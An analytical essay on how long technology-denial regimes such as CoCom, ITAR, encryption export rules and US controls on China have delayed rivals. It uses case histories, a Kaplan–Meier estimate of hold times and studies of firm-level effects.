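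Wicken reports in *The Kongsberg/Toshiba affair* that Kongsberg illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, though most were only slightly above CoCom's limit. Its computer division was close to bankruptcy and specialised in the kind of advanced system that CoCom restricted. Many European engineers also regarded CoCom as a way to protect American industry.

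The Moscow manager of the Japanese trading company revealed the sale in a letter to CoCom in December 1985, reportedly after trying to get money for keeping quiet. Pentagon officials maintained they had worked it out from clues. The public learned of the sale in April 1987.

Some American officials and politicians claimed that the new propellers had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level, and one senator said that NATO could now detect them from only 10 miles away, down from 200. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. King's College London cites damage estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, so no one knew the damage with any precision.

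The evidence that the machines made Soviet submarines impossible to track is weak, although Lind and Mastanduno write as if the machines did. American officials contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. If any submarines were already quieter before December 1983, the Japanese machines can't have been the reason. Officials first said that nine-axis machines had cut the submarine propellers, and later said that five-axis ones had. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, a Japanese refusal would have added little delay.

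CoCom could not punish anyone, so the Japanese and Norwegian governments did. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company more than $100 million in sales. The parent company's chairman and president resigned, and a Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

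The US State Department opposed mandatory sanctions in September 1987, arguing in papers the CIA has since released that cooperation with Japan and Norway was already improving those countries' export controls. Congress ordered sanctions anyway in 1988. According to a note in the US Code's *Multilateral export control violations* (2012), Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. For the same period, it barred the US government, with some exceptions, from buying from either company or its parent. The Senate had wanted to ban imports of all Toshiba goods for up to five years. A separate law kept Toshiba products out of American military shops until the end of 1991, except for microwave ovens assembled in the United States.

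Wicken attributes the American anger partly to the trade deficit with Japan and partly to a Pentagon office that publicised the affair because Congress and industry were pressing for looser export controls. American companies had also sold restricted technology to the Soviet bloc without causing such an outcry.

Toshiba Machine sold about $28 million worth of equipment, and the penalties cost it more than $100 million in exports. On those figures, the sale made commercial sense only if the company thought its chance of getting caught was below about 28 percent. Kongsberg's 13 years of illegal exports suggest that an estimate that low would have been reasonable.

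### Satellites without American parts

Extending American law to foreign goods can also create new suppliers, because it gives foreign companies a reason to stop using American parts. Lind and Mastanduno's main example is satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite, and engineers from American companies helped investigate. Congress feared their advice would improve Chinese missiles, and in 1999 it moved satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for exporting weapons.

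These rules kept satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets. Chinese launches were attractive because they cost up to 40 percent less than Western ones, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, and a Chinese rocket launched the first in 2005. Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that it was buying fewer American parts because the licensing delays were unacceptable.

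The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. The Space Review, using a different measure, reports a fall from 83 to 50 percent. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), William Reinsch, a former American export official, called the loss permanent.

*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) shows that the American export rules known as ITAR did not destroy the country's share of the satellite market. That share was already returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, under the same rules. Many of the satellites counted in 1996–1998, before the decline, had also been ordered under an earlier period of ITAR control, because the industry records revenue at launch, usually at least three years after the order. The fall after 1999 coincided with the dot-com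 crash, which bankrupted several American space companies. The best-selling ITAR-free satellite also contained controlled American parts for which some suppliers had failed to get licences.

Given Hoffner's figures, satellites are a better example of a rival finding another supplier than of lasting damage to the holder's industry. The Space Review notes that after the change, Chinese operators bought European satellites, and none chose a satellite subject to American export rules.

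Some American allies now have a similar reason to look for other suppliers of AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that states without their own leading AI companies have learned that they can lose access within days. But the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models, so most of these states cannot build their own equivalents.

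### Encryption, which anyone could copy

A supplier of milling machines has to build and ship another one for each customer, but software costs almost nothing to copy. Encryption software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and until 1996 the United States regulated exports of strong encryption as weapons exports. American companies could generally export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to try them all in days. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

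In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free strong-encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The mathematics was already public, and programmers outside the United States could write their own versions. After that, when American companies refused to sell strong encryption abroad, they lost sales without keeping it from anyone who wanted it. In January 2000 the US government allowed the export of most mass-market encryption products, of any key length, after a technical review.

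In this case, the number of companies in the coalition hardly mattered, because one leaked copy of software can supply every user in the world. A coalition of machine makers can survive one illegal sale, since the buyer gets only a few machines and will need spare parts.

### China's rare-earth controls

The Soviet Union had little to withhold from CoCom's members in return. China can retaliate because it refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and electronics. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them, including two used in magnets for electric cars and missiles. In October it announced controls on five more and, for the first time, on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares the controls on foreign products to US controls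 on foreign-made chips.

China suspended the October controls for a year as part of a deal between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months while the two governments negotiated a broader trade agreement, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences are still in force. China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but sales to American military users are still banned, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

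Such retaliation makes refusing to sell more expensive. In the two-supplier example, if the rival could inflict $30 million of damage on any ally that refused, the fine needed to deter a first sale would double to $60 million. Retaliation can also split the coalition. By August 2025 Trump had lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and on one of Nvidia's AI chips, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. Mastanduno says this angered allies, whom Washington had pressed to restrict their own sales.

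China also puts pressure on individual allies. It has told South Korean companies that they will lose access to Chinese rare earths if they sell equipment containing them to American military contractors. As the dominant supplier, China needs few partners to make such a threat work. But every threat, and every truce that lasts only two months, gives its customers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

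## From separate cases to a base rate

A government deciding whether a coalition is worth the effort wants to know how many years of delay to expect. One case is a poor guide, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb after four years of denial, while Pakistan took 21 years to get a centrifuge working. Forecasters usually pool the cases and use the typical delay as a base rate.

The table gives nine hold times in years. A plus sign marks an unfinished case, for which only a minimum is known.

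| Rival and technology | Denial begins | First success | Steady production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, atomic bomb | 1945 | 4 | 9 |
| Britain, atomic bomb | 1946 | 6 | no date |
| China, atomic bomb | 1945 | 19 | no date |
| Pakistan, centrifuge | 1960 | 21 | 23 |
| India, cryogenic engine | 1993 | 20 | 22 |
| China, fighter engine (WS-10) | 1989 | 16 | 30 |
| India, supercomputer with imported chips | 1987 | 4 | 6 |
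| China, supercomputer and server processors | 2015 | 1 | 3+ |
| China, EUV lithography | 2019 | 7+ | 7+ |

Some of these figures are less exact than they look. The 9 for the Soviet stockpile and the 16 for the WS-10 are upper limits, and the 22 for India depends on reading "the mid-2010s" as 2015. The row for Chinese computers combines TaihuLight, which was running on Chinese processors in 2016, with processors for ordinary servers, which had not reached steady production by 2018.

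### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

EUV is awkward to include. Seven years is not its hold time, but leaving it out throws away the fact that it has already lasted longer than four of the other cases. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1958, keeps that information. It gives the share of cases still holding after t years:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Each i marks a time when at least one rival succeeded. The number of rivals that succeeded then is dᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of cases in which denial was known to be still holding just before. The symbol ∏ means we multiply the terms for all such times up to t. An unfinished case counts towards nᵢ for as long as we know denial held, then drops out without counting as a success.

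For first success, nine cases are holding at the start. One ends after a year, so the share still holding is 8/9, or 0.89. Two of the remaining eight end at four years, which lowers the share to 0.89 × 6/8 = 0.67. EUV drops out of the count at seven years, which doesn't change the share at that point. But it makes the next success, at 16 years, one of four cases instead of one of five, so that success lowers the share by a quarter.

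| Years | Still holding (n) | Successes (d) | 1 − d/n | Share still holding, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 19 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The median is 16 years, the first time at which the share falls to a half or less. The share reaches three quarters at 4 years and one quarter at 20, so the middle half of the cases ends between those times. If we had treated the EUV case as ending in 2026, the median would have been 7 years. The last row is zero only because the longest case in the sample has ended, so it is not evidence that denial must fail by year 21.

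Seven cases have usable figures for steady production, and two of them are unfinished. For one of these, Chinese server processors, the data stop at three years, before a rival had succeeded in any of the cases, so it doesn't affect the result.

| Years | Still holding (n) | Successes (d) | 1 − d/n | Share still holding, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.63 |
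| 22 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.42 |
| 23 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The median here is 22 years, and the middle half of cases runs from 9 to 23. The medians for first success and steady production come from different sets of cases, so the six-year difference between them doesn't show that rivals typically need six years to get from one to the other. In the five cases with both dates, the gap was two years in three cases, five years for the Soviet bomb and 14 years for the WS-10.

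Dropping any one of the five longest cases, including EUV, changes the median time to first success from 16 years to 6. The share of denials still holding then falls to exactly one half at year six and stays there for at least ten years, so any figure in that range would be defensible as the median. The sample has no typical length. Four cases ended within six years and four lasted between 16 and 21, so the median depends on which group has one more member. The first and third quartiles hardly change.

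The steady-production median looks more stable, since it stays at 22 or 23 years whichever case we drop. But dropping the Soviet bomb shifts the middle half of the cases from 9–23 years to 22–30. Both medians also depend on the starting date. Pakistan's count begins in 1960, when the holders agreed on secrecy, although A. Q. Khan did not steal the designs until 1975. Counting from the theft cuts Pakistan's time to first success to six years and its time to steady production to eight. The medians then fall to six and nine years.

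### Why the median is not a forecast

The 0.56 in the first calculation is an unreliable estimate of the chance that a new embargo will last ten years. The nine cases are not a random sample of all the embargoes in history, and even if they were, the usual margin of error would be about 32 percentage points either way.

These cases have been written about because they are famous, so the sample probably has too many extremes. People remember the Soviet bomb partly because it came so early and the Chinese jet engine partly because it took so long. Choosing different cases would also have changed the result. Pakistan is the only centrifuge case in the table, but China had a second-generation centrifuge within four years of the 1960 agreement, and Iran needed 46 years to enrich uranium in a small cascade.

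The nine cases are also linked, so they provide less information than nine independent cases would. China is the rival in four of them and India in two, and the United States took part in the denial every time. If China's industrial policy or American enforcement was unusual, that affects several cases at once.

Programmes that governments abandoned are a harder problem. The formula assumes that a case that drops out had the same prospects as those that stayed in, but Argentina gave up the Condor II missile because its prospects were bad. Programmes that never began pose the same problem on a larger scale. Most states have faced nuclear secrecy since 1945 or since their independence, and have never built a bomb. If the table included all of them, denial would still be holding in more than half of its cases, so there would be no median. Restricting the table to states that tried means it measures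 how long denial held against determined rivals.

A forecaster might still use the table for EUV by looking only at cases that had already lasted seven years. All four such cases lasted at least 16 years. That is a reason not to expect success very soon, but the technologies involved (a bomb, a centrifuge, a rocket engine and a jet engine) are not much like a lithography machine.

### Catching up without denial

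The added delay is the hold time minus H₀, the time the rival would have needed anyway. Studies of imitation between companies are one source for H₀, because firms often copy each other without any government forbidding it. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reported on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitators took 70 percent as long as the innovator to get from the start of research to the sale of the product, and spent 65 percent as much.

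Products varied widely around this average. For half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more than 100 percent. About a seventh of the products cost at least as much to copy as to invent. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* attributes many of these cases to know-how that the innovator had built up on related products and that patents do not reveal. Tacit knowledge of this kind also slowed the copying of bombs and jet engines.

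The United States took about three years to build the bomb, so at the 70 percent ratio an average imitator would have needed about two. The Soviet Union took four, which suggests an added delay of roughly two years. Ratios between 40 and 100 percent would give an added delay of one to three years. These estimates of the delay are probably too high, because Mansfield's imitators were established firms in the same economy as the innovator, while the Soviet Union had to create a uranium industry after a devastating war.

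The AI Futures Project's longer method for EUV assumes that China will need the same 23 years that the industry took, which amounts to a ratio of 100 percent. At 70 percent, China would need 16 years, and the forecasts of 2038 and 2044 would become 2031 and 2037. The historical cases give little support for that discount. The next four countries to build a bomb after the United States all took at least as long as it did.

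Patents are a milder form of denial than an embargo that includes secrecy, because a patent forbids others to use a design but publishes it. Mansfield asked firms how long patents had delayed their imitators. For about half of the innovations, the firms thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months. For about 15 percent, they estimated a delay of four years or more. Competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. A barrier can therefore add little delay in many cases and years in a few.

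Copying between companies has also become much faster. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) found that, across 46 major products, the time from launch until competitors began to enter the market fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. According to the Gillis, weapons became slower to copy over roughly the same century. Both can be true because companies in one country can hire each other's engineers and buy from the same suppliers, while a state under embargo often can't.

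Technology has spread slowly between countries even without an embargo. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. All the finished hold times in the table are shorter than that, so a 20-year lag does not by itself show that denial worked. But 45 years is a poor estimate of H₀ for China or the Soviet Union, because the average includes many poor countries and newer technologies have spread faster. Adoption also refers to use rather than production, and a country can use tractors for decades without making any.

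Rivalry may shorten H₀. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. They attribute this to governments' fear of falling behind, which makes them more willing to override the domestic industries that new technology would hurt. Holders tend to deny technology to states that already have this fear, and those states would probably have caught up faster than average even without denial.

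### Goods that were sold freely

A further check is to look at technologies that a country could buy but still did not learn to make. China has been able to import airliner engines almost without interruption, yet it has none of its own in service. Its lithography industry made little progress in the 17 years when Chinese chipmakers could buy most of what they wanted from ASML. China also needed decades to produce the Spey engine under licence, even with Rolls-Royce's help. The main counterexample is the Nene jet engine, which the Soviet Union bought in 1946 and was copying by 1948.

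These cases suggest that H₀ is long for difficult machines, though partly because there is less reason to build a machine that can be bought. Denial makes the work harder but also more urgent, so the delay it adds is the net effect of the two.

The table collects the rough estimates of added delay that the record allows.

| Case | Estimated added delay in years | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
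| Soviet bomb, first success | 1–3 | Mansfield's ratios applied to the American programme |
| Centrifuges in an industrial country | 3 | Union Carbide's 1964 forecasts with and without American knowledge |
| India's cryogenic engine, first success | 9–12 | ISRO's forecasts with and without Russian help |
| China's WS-10, steady production | small, perhaps none | Time China took to produce the Spey |
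| India's supercomputer | possibly negative | Delays over the Cray helped to start the Indian project |
| China's immersion DUV machines | possibly negative | Slow progress while ASML sold freely |

Only India's engine has an estimate above three years, and that estimate depends on a forecast ISRO had used to justify buying from abroad. The supplier had agreed to train ISRO and then withdrew. Most of the other rivals would not have received such training even without an embargo, because companies seldom train their competitors.

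### Chinese firms under American controls

Economists studying recent controls have a control group, which historians of the bomb lack. Since 2018 the United States has added hundreds of Chinese organisations to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign buyers that American companies need a licence to supply. For most of the Chinese organisations, officials start from a presumption of refusal. Most of the studies compare how firms changed after being listed with how similar unlisted firms changed over the same years.

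*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing cut firms' revenue by 58 percent on average, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth. The firms' solvency did not change, which suggests that listing shrinks firms without bankrupting them. But only 149 of 1,227 listed firms had enough data, and each needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so the sample excluded any firm that collapsed in the second year.

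Two findings on research spending seem to conflict, but a fall in firm size could explain both. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised research intensity, meaning research spending relative to a firm's size, by 16.58 percent in the following year, with little or negative effect on research output. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) used data from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant change in the spending itself, although the firms' assets fell. If a firm's size fell by 14 percent and its research budget stayed the same, its research intensity would rise by about 16 percent. The listed firms may therefore have protected their research while the rest of the business contracted, rather than becoming more innovative.

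Averages also hide what happened at very important firms. Huawei, which the United States added to its Entity List in 2019, raised its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. Hayakawa and Yang also found that firms facing the strictest licensing policy received more government subsidies, while those facing case-by-case review built up their inventories.

Patent studies have found effects in opposite directions. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched 182 firms on the U.S. Entity List to patent records and found that listing reduced their patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's domestic stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, reports a significant increase in both patent applications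 and research spending. The two samples differ, which matters because the effect in Cao and colleagues' study varied by type of firm. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, for which the controls cut off people as well as goods. Firms without such partners filed more patents after listing.

The strongest evidence that denial encourages substitutes comes from an American export rule that took effect in 2007. Officials had drafted a list in 2006 of 77 categories of goods with military uses that they wanted to keep from China, but dropped 18 from the final rule. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55 percent, so other foreign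 suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected firms raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. Among the Chinese companies that supplied them with such goods, patent applications related to the restricted technologies more than quadrupled.

The comparison is imperfect because officials chose which goods to drop partly by whether China could get them elsewhere, so importers of those goods may have had less reason to look for substitutes. China's economy was also growing much faster then. But later studies support the same conclusion about suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that restricted Chinese firms replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones, and that the American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply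 knowledge to the restricted ones.

These studies suggest that controls shrink the firms they target and speed up work on domestic substitutes, mainly by sending customers to Chinese suppliers. None measures when a substitute first worked or when a factory could make it reliably, so none shows how much delay the controls added. A supplier can quadruple its patents and still be many years from making a reliable machine. New orders can lead to output much sooner when the product is easier to make. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers have turned to domestic chips since the controls of 2022 and 2023, most visibly for older types, for which China now has about half the world's manufacturing capacity.

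## Which features predicted durable denial

The pooled hold times fall into a short group and a long group, and a forecaster needs to know which one a new case is likely to join. Several studies compare technologies to answer a similar question, but most focus more on explaining who leads in a technology than on how long rivals take to make their own.

### Radar, the bomb and stealth

Brow, a US Air Force intelligence officer, compares three military technologies. Britain's advantage in early-warning radar lasted about nine months in 1940. The American advantage lasted four years in atomic bombs and nearly twenty in stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. Brow tries to explain these differences with four variables: the political context, scientific and industrial capacity, security, and how well a state integrated the technology into its forces and strategy.

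Britain's advantage in radar came from integration. By 1938 Germany had more accurate radars, but Britain connected its cruder stations to a command system that sent fighters up only when bombers approached. Each German unit relied on its own radar. The nine months therefore don't measure how long denial held, because Germany already had radar.

Stealth depended on solving a problem that most aircraft designers thought hopeless. The distance R at which a radar detects an aircraft varies only with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section σ, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves:

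R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the distance at which radar can detect it by only 16 percent. In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to shorten that distance tenfold. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick 2021) explains that this meant cutting the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. Lockheed won the contract for a prototype in April 1976, and the government then kept even the programme's existence secret. It acknowledged its stealth fighter in November 1988.

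Brow counts the stealth advantage from the mid-1980s to 2002, but the end date is hard to defend. In 2002 a Washington think tank published its first public papers on anti-access strategies, in which a state uses missiles and air defences to keep American forces at a distance. These strategies are countermeasures, and no rival had its own stealth aircraft that year. Russia's was still not operational when Brow wrote in 2017. China's J-20 entered service that year, so the hold time for China was 33 years if we count from 1984, when American intelligence was already confident of its lead. But China began its stealth programme only in the early 2000s, so about half of that time passed before it tried.

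Brow concludes that integration and an unstable political context matter most, and that security extends an advantage only slightly, but three cases are too few to rank four variables. Brow also ranks industrial capacity low, reasoning that a state must have it to compete. That makes sense for Germany and the Soviet Union, but rivals such as Pakistan and China differ enormously in industrial capacity, so a study of denial can't assume that every rival has enough.

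### Cost, partners and complexity

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who debated the Gillis, has a broader theory of how military innovations spread. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state needs both the money to buy or build an innovation and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to use it. Either requirement can slow the spread. Atomic bombs are very expensive, but a government can acquire them without reorganising its army. Germany could afford an air-defence system like Britain's, but its armed forces had not organised one by 1940.

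The theory explains who adopts an innovation, but a state can adopt a weapon without being able to make it. China flew modern fighters with imported Russian engines for years before it could make a dependable engine itself. High cost also predicts how many states will build a technology better than it predicts how quickly a determined state will. The Soviet Union built the bomb in four years because Stalin was willing to pay for it.

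Goswami's 2026 study for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, finds that denial works only when several countries jointly keep tight control of the supply chain, the rival can't adapt or build up its own capabilities, and no other partner will help it. These conditions rarely occur together. China acted alone when it cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. Japan had the research base to develop recycling and substitute materials, and it could turn to other suppliers. Within five years, it had greatly reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

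Goswami's example of complete success, Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, is a poor one. As Hymans pointed out, export bans were weak at the time, so they can't explain much of the programme's failure. India's cryogenic rocket engine raises the opposite problem. Goswami puts India's space programme among the most resilient rivals, with strong research and a willing partner in Russia, yet the engine took 20 years.

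CSIS's *Tech Edge* (2026), from another Washington think tank, classifies technologies by how widely the economy uses them and how complex their production is.

| | Broad use | Narrow use |
|---|---|---|
| **More complex production** | Stack: AI, advanced chips | Precision: jet engines, lithography machines |
| **Less complex production** | Production: high-end machine tools | Base: rare earths, steel, batteries |

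Precision technologies depend on demanding certification and on partnerships that take decades to build. Jet engines and lithography, where denial held for a long time, fit this description, which is also consistent with the Gillis' argument that complexity slows copying. Denying uranium ore, which would count as a Base material, delayed the Soviet Union only briefly. But CSIS also finds that China can't compete in high-end machine tools, so a technology with less complex production can be hard to copy too. One of CSIS's main examples of a Precision technology is the airliner engine, which Western companies sold to China almost without interruption. The typology may predict which technologies are slow to copy under any policy rather than where denial adds delay.

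### Testing one feature at a time

These studies and the earlier cases suggest eight features that might predict durable denial. For each feature, at least one case fits and at least one does not.

Tacit knowledge is the most obvious candidate, and stealth aircraft are an example. Westwick describes radar-absorbing materials whose behavior changed with temperature, pressure and humidity, so workers had to learn how to handle them. Lockheed and Northrop, the two companies that built stealth aircraft, kept designers and production staff in the same building. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret aircraft division, said that the Soviet Union could not have built the company's SR-71 spy plane even from the blueprints, because it lacked the skill to cut, shape and weld titanium. Johnson was not a neutral judge, but China's experience with the Spey engine supports his general point.

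The Soviet bomb doesn't fit the pattern of tacit knowledge prolonging denial. Building it took a great deal of practical skill, by MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, but denial held for only four years. Tacit knowledge is also hard to measure in advance. An analyst who infers it from slow copying can't then use it to explain why copying was slow.

A technology with many specialised suppliers should also take longer to copy, because a rival has to replace those suppliers. EUV lithography fits this pattern so far, since ASML relies on thousands of suppliers and China has no working machine after seven years. Iran's centrifuges don't fit it, because Iran took 21 years from the start of its programme even though Kemp found that small teams could build a simple centrifuge with ordinary workshop equipment. One reason for the delay was that Iran had bought a harder design.

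Engineers learn from each test, so slow testing should mean slow copying. The WS-10 fits this pattern, because many of its faults appeared only in use, and 14 years passed between its certification and steady production. Whether India's cryogenic engine fits depends on how we measure slow testing. A full test lasts only 12 minutes, but almost four years passed between the engine's failed first flight and its first success. Without a common measure, it is too easy to choose whichever definition suits the case.

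Goswami argues that denial works less well where technology changes quickly. India's supercomputer fits this pattern, since fast, cheap imported processors let India match a Cray within four years. The Soviet bomb is an exception, because denial held only briefly even though the basic technology was stable.

How long denial lasts depends heavily on what counts as catching up. When the leading technology improves quickly, last year's product soon becomes easy to match, but parity with the leader becomes harder to reach. The Soviet Union had a copy of IBM's System/360 after about seven years but still hadn't caught up with IBM after 27. Fighter engines change more slowly. According to Holderness and colleagues, the French company Safran began producing its most advanced fighter engine, the M88, nearly 30 years ago and has upgraded it gradually since.

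Denial should also last longer when a rival needs many units. China needed only one TaihuLight, but its air force needs hundreds of engines. India's cryogenic engine is again the exception, because each rocket needs only one and the first successful flight still took 20 years.

A strong industrial base should help the rival. Eleven of the 14 countries that Kemp counts as having developed centrifuges independently were rich or heavily industrial, while Pakistan and Iran were neither and took much longer. India is an exception, because it had no comparable chip industry and used imported processors to build a supercomputer that matched the Cray.

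How badly countries wanted the technology also varied. Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority within two weeks of Hiroshima, while France didn't decide to build one until nine years after. But Iran wanted centrifuges enough to run a secret programme for more than 15 years, and it still progressed slowly.

Finally, denial should last longer when the rival can't turn to an outside supplier. Stealth aircraft fit this pattern, since for decades only the United States had them. Fighter engines are an exception. Holderness and colleagues note that the French engine maker Safran has no formal links to the United States, so Washington never controlled the whole supply, and Russia sold China complete engines for years. China still took 30 years to bring its own WS-10 engine into steady production.

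### The cases side by side

The table rates ten cases on the eight features, and its first row shows the rating expected for each feature when a hold is long. A hold counts as long if the rival took more than ten years to first succeed. The ratings are rough judgements by someone who already knows how the cases ended, which favours features that seem to explain the outcome.

| Rival and technology | Years to first success | Tacit knowledge | Specialised suppliers | Test cycle | Frontier | Output needed | Industrial base | Urgency | Outside suppliers |
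|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rating expected in a long hold* | over 10 | high | many | long | slow | large | weak | low | none |
| China, TaihuLight | 1 | low | many | short | fast | small | strong | high | none |
| Soviet Union, atomic bomb | 4 | high | few | short | slow | small | strong | high | none |
| India, supercomputer | 4 | low | many | short | fast | small | weak | high | some |
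| Soviet Union, System/360 type | about 7 | low | many | short | fast | large | strong | high | some |
| China, WS-10 | at most 16 | high | many | long | slow | large | weak | low | some |
| India, cryogenic engine | 20 | high | few | short | slow | small | weak | low | some |
| Pakistan, centrifuge | 21 | high | few | short | slow | large | weak | high | some |
| China, stealth fighter | at most 33 | high | many | long | slow | large | weak | low | none |
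| Iran, centrifuge | 46 | high | few | short | slow | large | weak | high | some |
| China, EUV (unfinished) | 7+ | high | many | long | fast | large | strong | high | none |
| *Finished cases that fit, out of 9* | | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Tacit knowledge, a slow frontier and a weak industrial base each fit the outcome in eight of the nine finished cases. The effects of tacit knowledge and a slow frontier can't be separated, because the six technologies that needed more tacit knowledge all had a slow frontier, and the three that needed less, all computers, had a fast one. EUV is the only case in the table that combines a great deal of tacit knowledge with a fast frontier. If China takes well over ten years to build a working EUV machine, that would be evidence that tacit knowledge matters more than a slow frontier.

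Only two finished cases help separate the effect of tacit knowledge from that of the industrial base, and they suggest opposite conclusions. The Soviet Union built the bomb in four years with a large industrial base, even though the bomb required a lot of tacit knowledge, which suggests that industry matters more. India also succeeded in four years, with a weak industrial base but a technology that required less tacit knowledge, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters more. India's case is weaker evidence about industry, though, because India used imported chips.

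The scores also depend on a few debatable choices. If we count the denial to Pakistan from the 1975 theft, it lasted only six years, and all three leading features fit seven cases instead of eight. If we rate both centrifuges low on tacit knowledge, which would suit the simple machines in Kemp's survey, that feature fits only six. The fits could also be partly due to chance. Tossing a coin for each case would fit at least eight of the nine about 2 percent of the time. With eight independent features, the chance that at least one would do so well is about 15 percent.

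The absence of outside suppliers is among the worst predictors of durable denial. In four of the five long holds, the rival could buy the finished product or important parts abroad. Weak rivals buy abroad because they can't make the product themselves, so these purchases didn't necessarily cause the delay. The rating also doesn't measure how long a rival goes without a product, which may be what the holder cares about most.

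### Secrecy alone, money alone

Stealth best supports the view that secrecy decides how long a lead lasts. Alan Brown, a Lockheed engineer whom Brow quotes, said that secrecy also served to "deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved". The theory itself was not secret. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had worked out much of it, and Lockheed relied on a paper of his that American intelligence translated in 1971. Soviet planners might have pushed the idea harder if they had known how well it worked.

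But secrecy can't explain most of the hold time. The United States acknowledged its stealth fighter in 1988 and used it over Baghdad in 1991, showing every government that it worked. China's J-20 entered service 26 years after those flights. The atomic bomb was kept strictly secret, but the hold was short. The Spey engine was hardly secret, since Rolls-Royce had agreed to teach China to make it, but production still took decades.

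Spending also fits the outcome in some cases but not others. It fits in aircraft engines, on which China has spent far more than India. It doesn't fit in radar or stealth, where the state with fewer overall resources led. Brow compares states with an index that averages their shares of the world's military personnel, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, total population and urban population. In 1940 Germany scored 0.171 and Britain 0.094, yet Britain had the advantage in radar. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of that year cost about as much as one battleship. In the 1980s the Soviet Union scored 0.16 to 0.17 and the United States 0.12 to 0.13, but only the United States had stealth aircraft.

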